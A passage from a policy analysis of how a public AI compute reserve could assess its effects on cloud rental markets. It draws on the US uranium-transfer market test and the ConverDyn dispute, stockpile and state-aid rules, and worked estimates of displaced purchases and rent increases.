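According to ExchangeMonitor, ConverDyn called the 2015 cut a "token reduction" and argued that the department could raise the transfers again at any time. In its comments, ConverDyn (2015) also objected that officials kept suggesting it had supplied too little financial information without saying what was missing. The two sides settled in 2016, according to RadWaste Monitor's *ConverDyn Settles With DOE Over Uranium Transfers* (2016).

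An assessor of a compute reserve's market effects would depend on cloud companies for data. Before asking for comments, the assessor should publish a list of the figures it needs, so that a company can't withhold them and then complain that the assessor ignored the company's losses.

### When the test applies to the American fuel reserve

The duty to assess doesn't apply while the American Assured Fuel Supply is only storing its uranium. The 2011 Federal Register notice provides for an assessment for transactions that "trigger the requirements of section 3112(d)". An ordinary sale to an American company refueling a commercial reactor, in the United States or abroad, appears to trigger them. The Secretary could avoid the assessment by determining that a sale served national security, and might be able to argue this if an ally had lost its fuel supply. The exemption for nonprofits wouldn't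 apply, because it excludes commercial power generation.

A sale from the reserve could be large enough to affect the uranium market. In 2015 the department calculated that producing 60 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at 4.95%, the enrichment level the reserve generally holds, would take about 555 tonnes of natural uranium. At that rate, the reserve's 230 tonnes are equivalent to about 2,100 tonnes of natural uranium, as much as the 2015 determination allowed in a full year. A single reactor reload is equivalent to roughly 350 tonnes. The last-resort rule should limit any harm to the market.

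The assessment could take longer than the buyer can wait. The 2015 determination came almost five months after the first request for comments, and the 2017 one took nine months. The Secretary could save time by approving a limited amount, such as one reload a year, before anybody needed it. The department would have to renew this approval at least every two years.

### Minerals and the IAEA bank

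The National Defense Stockpile, an American reserve of metals and other materials for national emergencies, works under a rule that is broader but weaker than the uranium test. The Strategic and Critical Materials Stock Piling Act requires the stockpile's managers to try to avoid "undue disruption" of the usual markets when they buy or sell. The rule protects processors and consumers as well as producers, but managers don't have to certify that a sale will do no material harm.

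Congress created a Market Impact Committee in the early 1990s to advise the stockpile's manager on the economic effects of planned purchases and sales. The Commerce and State Departments co-chaired it. The committee routinely asked for public comments on the annual plan, which set a maximum quantity for each material, though actual purchases and sales could be smaller depending on the market. Congress amends the stockpile law often, so anyone copying this arrangement for compute should first check the committee's current role.

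The IAEA bank's criteria for releasing fuel include no comparable test. To avoid distorting the market, the bank relies on its small size and on charging buyers the full cost of restocking.

### Duties on compute programmes

California's SB 53 doesn't require the CalCompute report to cover the cluster's effect on rents or private providers, but the report could still include it. The report must survey the state's cloud infrastructure anyway, so adding current prices and spare capacity would take little extra work.

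NAIRR's reviews of individual projects don't assess market effects, so they wouldn't show whether the programme's free compute hours were replacing paid ones. The bill to make NAIRR permanent would be a natural place to require a market assessment.

The EU's general law on state aid can cover compute. It restricts public support that favours particular companies, distorts competition and affects trade between member states. A government that planned to give start-ups free time on a national gigafactory would normally have to notify the European Commission and wait for approval, though small amounts of aid and some kinds of research aid are exempt from this individual review. The Commission publishes its decisions with business secrets removed.

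State-aid law applies to national governments, so it generally doesn't cover computing time that an EU body allocates from the EU's own share. EuroHPC's rules on who may use that time, and for what, can limit the effect on cloud providers, but they don't measure it. Requiring companies to publish their results gives no estimate of the sales that cloud providers lose.

Britain's Subsidy Control Act of 2022 separates the duty to assess from the duty to publish. Before giving a subsidy, a public body must normally consider whether the benefits outweigh the harm to competition and investment. For awards above £100,000, it must also enter the details in a public database. The compute awards to the six start-ups, which averaged £2.3 million, would be well above that threshold if the hours counted as subsidies, as free hours normally would. A rival could then look up who got how much, but not the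 government's full reasoning.

Subsidy reviews of this kind focus on whether recipients gain an unfair advantage over competitors. They are less suited to finding out whether a reserve has raised the price of renting compute for a university that never applied.

### What an assessment for compute would contain

An assessor would start by recording prices before anyone announces the reserve, since an announcement can change them. It would need separate prices for each type of chip and length of contract, preferably from completed rentals. It would also need to record waiting times, since a shortage may not show up in prices.

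The next figure is the share of capacity the reserve would take, both of the whole market and of the chips available on short terms. The assessor should apply the rent formula to each share, using a range of elasticities.

Displaced purchases are harder to estimate. Applicants who are asked whether they would have bought the hours anyway have an obvious reason to say no, so a lottery gives better evidence. Suppose 200 equally qualified teams apply, 100 win 10,000 GPU-hours each, and the losers get nothing. Over the next year, the losers rent an average of 4,000 hours each from commercial suppliers, and the winners rent 1,000. Each award has replaced about 3,000 hours of purchases, or 30% of its size. The trustee would have to offer the losers something in return for reporting what they rented, such as priority in the next round.

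Small providers need a separate estimate because an average can hide serious losses. In the 2015 analysis, government uranium was less than 4% of world demand, yet the consultant had expected ConverDyn to lose 7% to 8% of its sales. Suppose a reserve gives small firms 1.75 million GPU-hours a year, and 30% of those hours replace ones the firms would have bought. Providers would lose 525,000 hours of business, worth about $1.4 million at $2.74 an hour. That loss would be negligible for a company with 100,000 chips. A local provider with 500 chips can sell at most 4.38 million hours a year, so it would lose sales equal to 12% of its capacity if all the displaced customers were its own.

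After one year the assessor would compare its forecast with what happened. The two years that a uranium determination can last would be too long here, because rents can rise by more than half in one year. As with oil releases, a before-and-after comparison isn't enough, so the assessor could compare rents for the reserve's chips with rents for a similar chip that the reserve didn't buy. If short-term H100 rents rose 40% and rents for the other chip rose 34%, the reserve might have caused the six-point difference. The true effect could be larger, because customers who couldn't get H100s may have rented the other chip and pushed up its price too.

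For a small reserve, a two-page estimate and the review after a year would probably be enough if even the most pessimistic reasonable elasticities imply a price rise of less than 0.5% in the most affected part of the market.

### Whether to publish before acting

Suppliers may charge more if they know a buyer's plans, such as that a trustee must rent 1,000 H100s in March. Renting those chips for a year costs about $24 million at $2.74 an hour each, so a 5% increase would cost the trustee another $1.2 million.

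According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, department officials reported in 2014 that uranium companies wanted the department above all to be transparent and predictable. Those companies were competing with a government seller, and advance notice helped them plan. Chip suppliers, by contrast, would be selling to the reserve and could use advance notice to charge it more. The case for secrecy is therefore much stronger for the reserve's purchases than for the compute hours it releases.

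The minerals stockpile suggests a compromise. A trustee could publish its method, its expected effect on rents and the maximum it might buy that year, but keep the dates, chosen suppliers and highest acceptable price confidential until it signed the contracts. Some suppliers would still guess that a purchase was coming, but they wouldn't know when, or whether the trustee would buy less than the maximum.

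Delay is a serious objection in an emergency, since researchers who need chips during a pandemic can't wait five months for two rounds of comments. The trustee could assess emergency releases in advance as a group, up to a fixed number of hours, and publish an account of each one within a month. It should still assess any purchase of replacement chips separately, because buying them in a shortage could do more harm than the release.

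Publication also gives incumbents material for lawsuits. ConverDyn relied on the department's own consultant to argue that the transfers were harmful, and a large cloud company could afford a much longer lawsuit. Even ConverDyn's unsuccessful request for an order led the department to postpone its first transfer by 16 days. A delay that long could take up more than a quarter of a team's eight-week project.

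Secrecy wouldn't reliably prevent such suits, though. ConverDyn sued over a determination that the department had made without inviting public comment, and it complained, among other things, that the department had also adopted its 2013 uranium plan without a comment process. A legislature could reduce the disruption by setting a short deadline for challenges and letting awards already under way continue while a court reviews the assessment. A small provider that the reserve was putting out of business could still ask the court to stop new awards.
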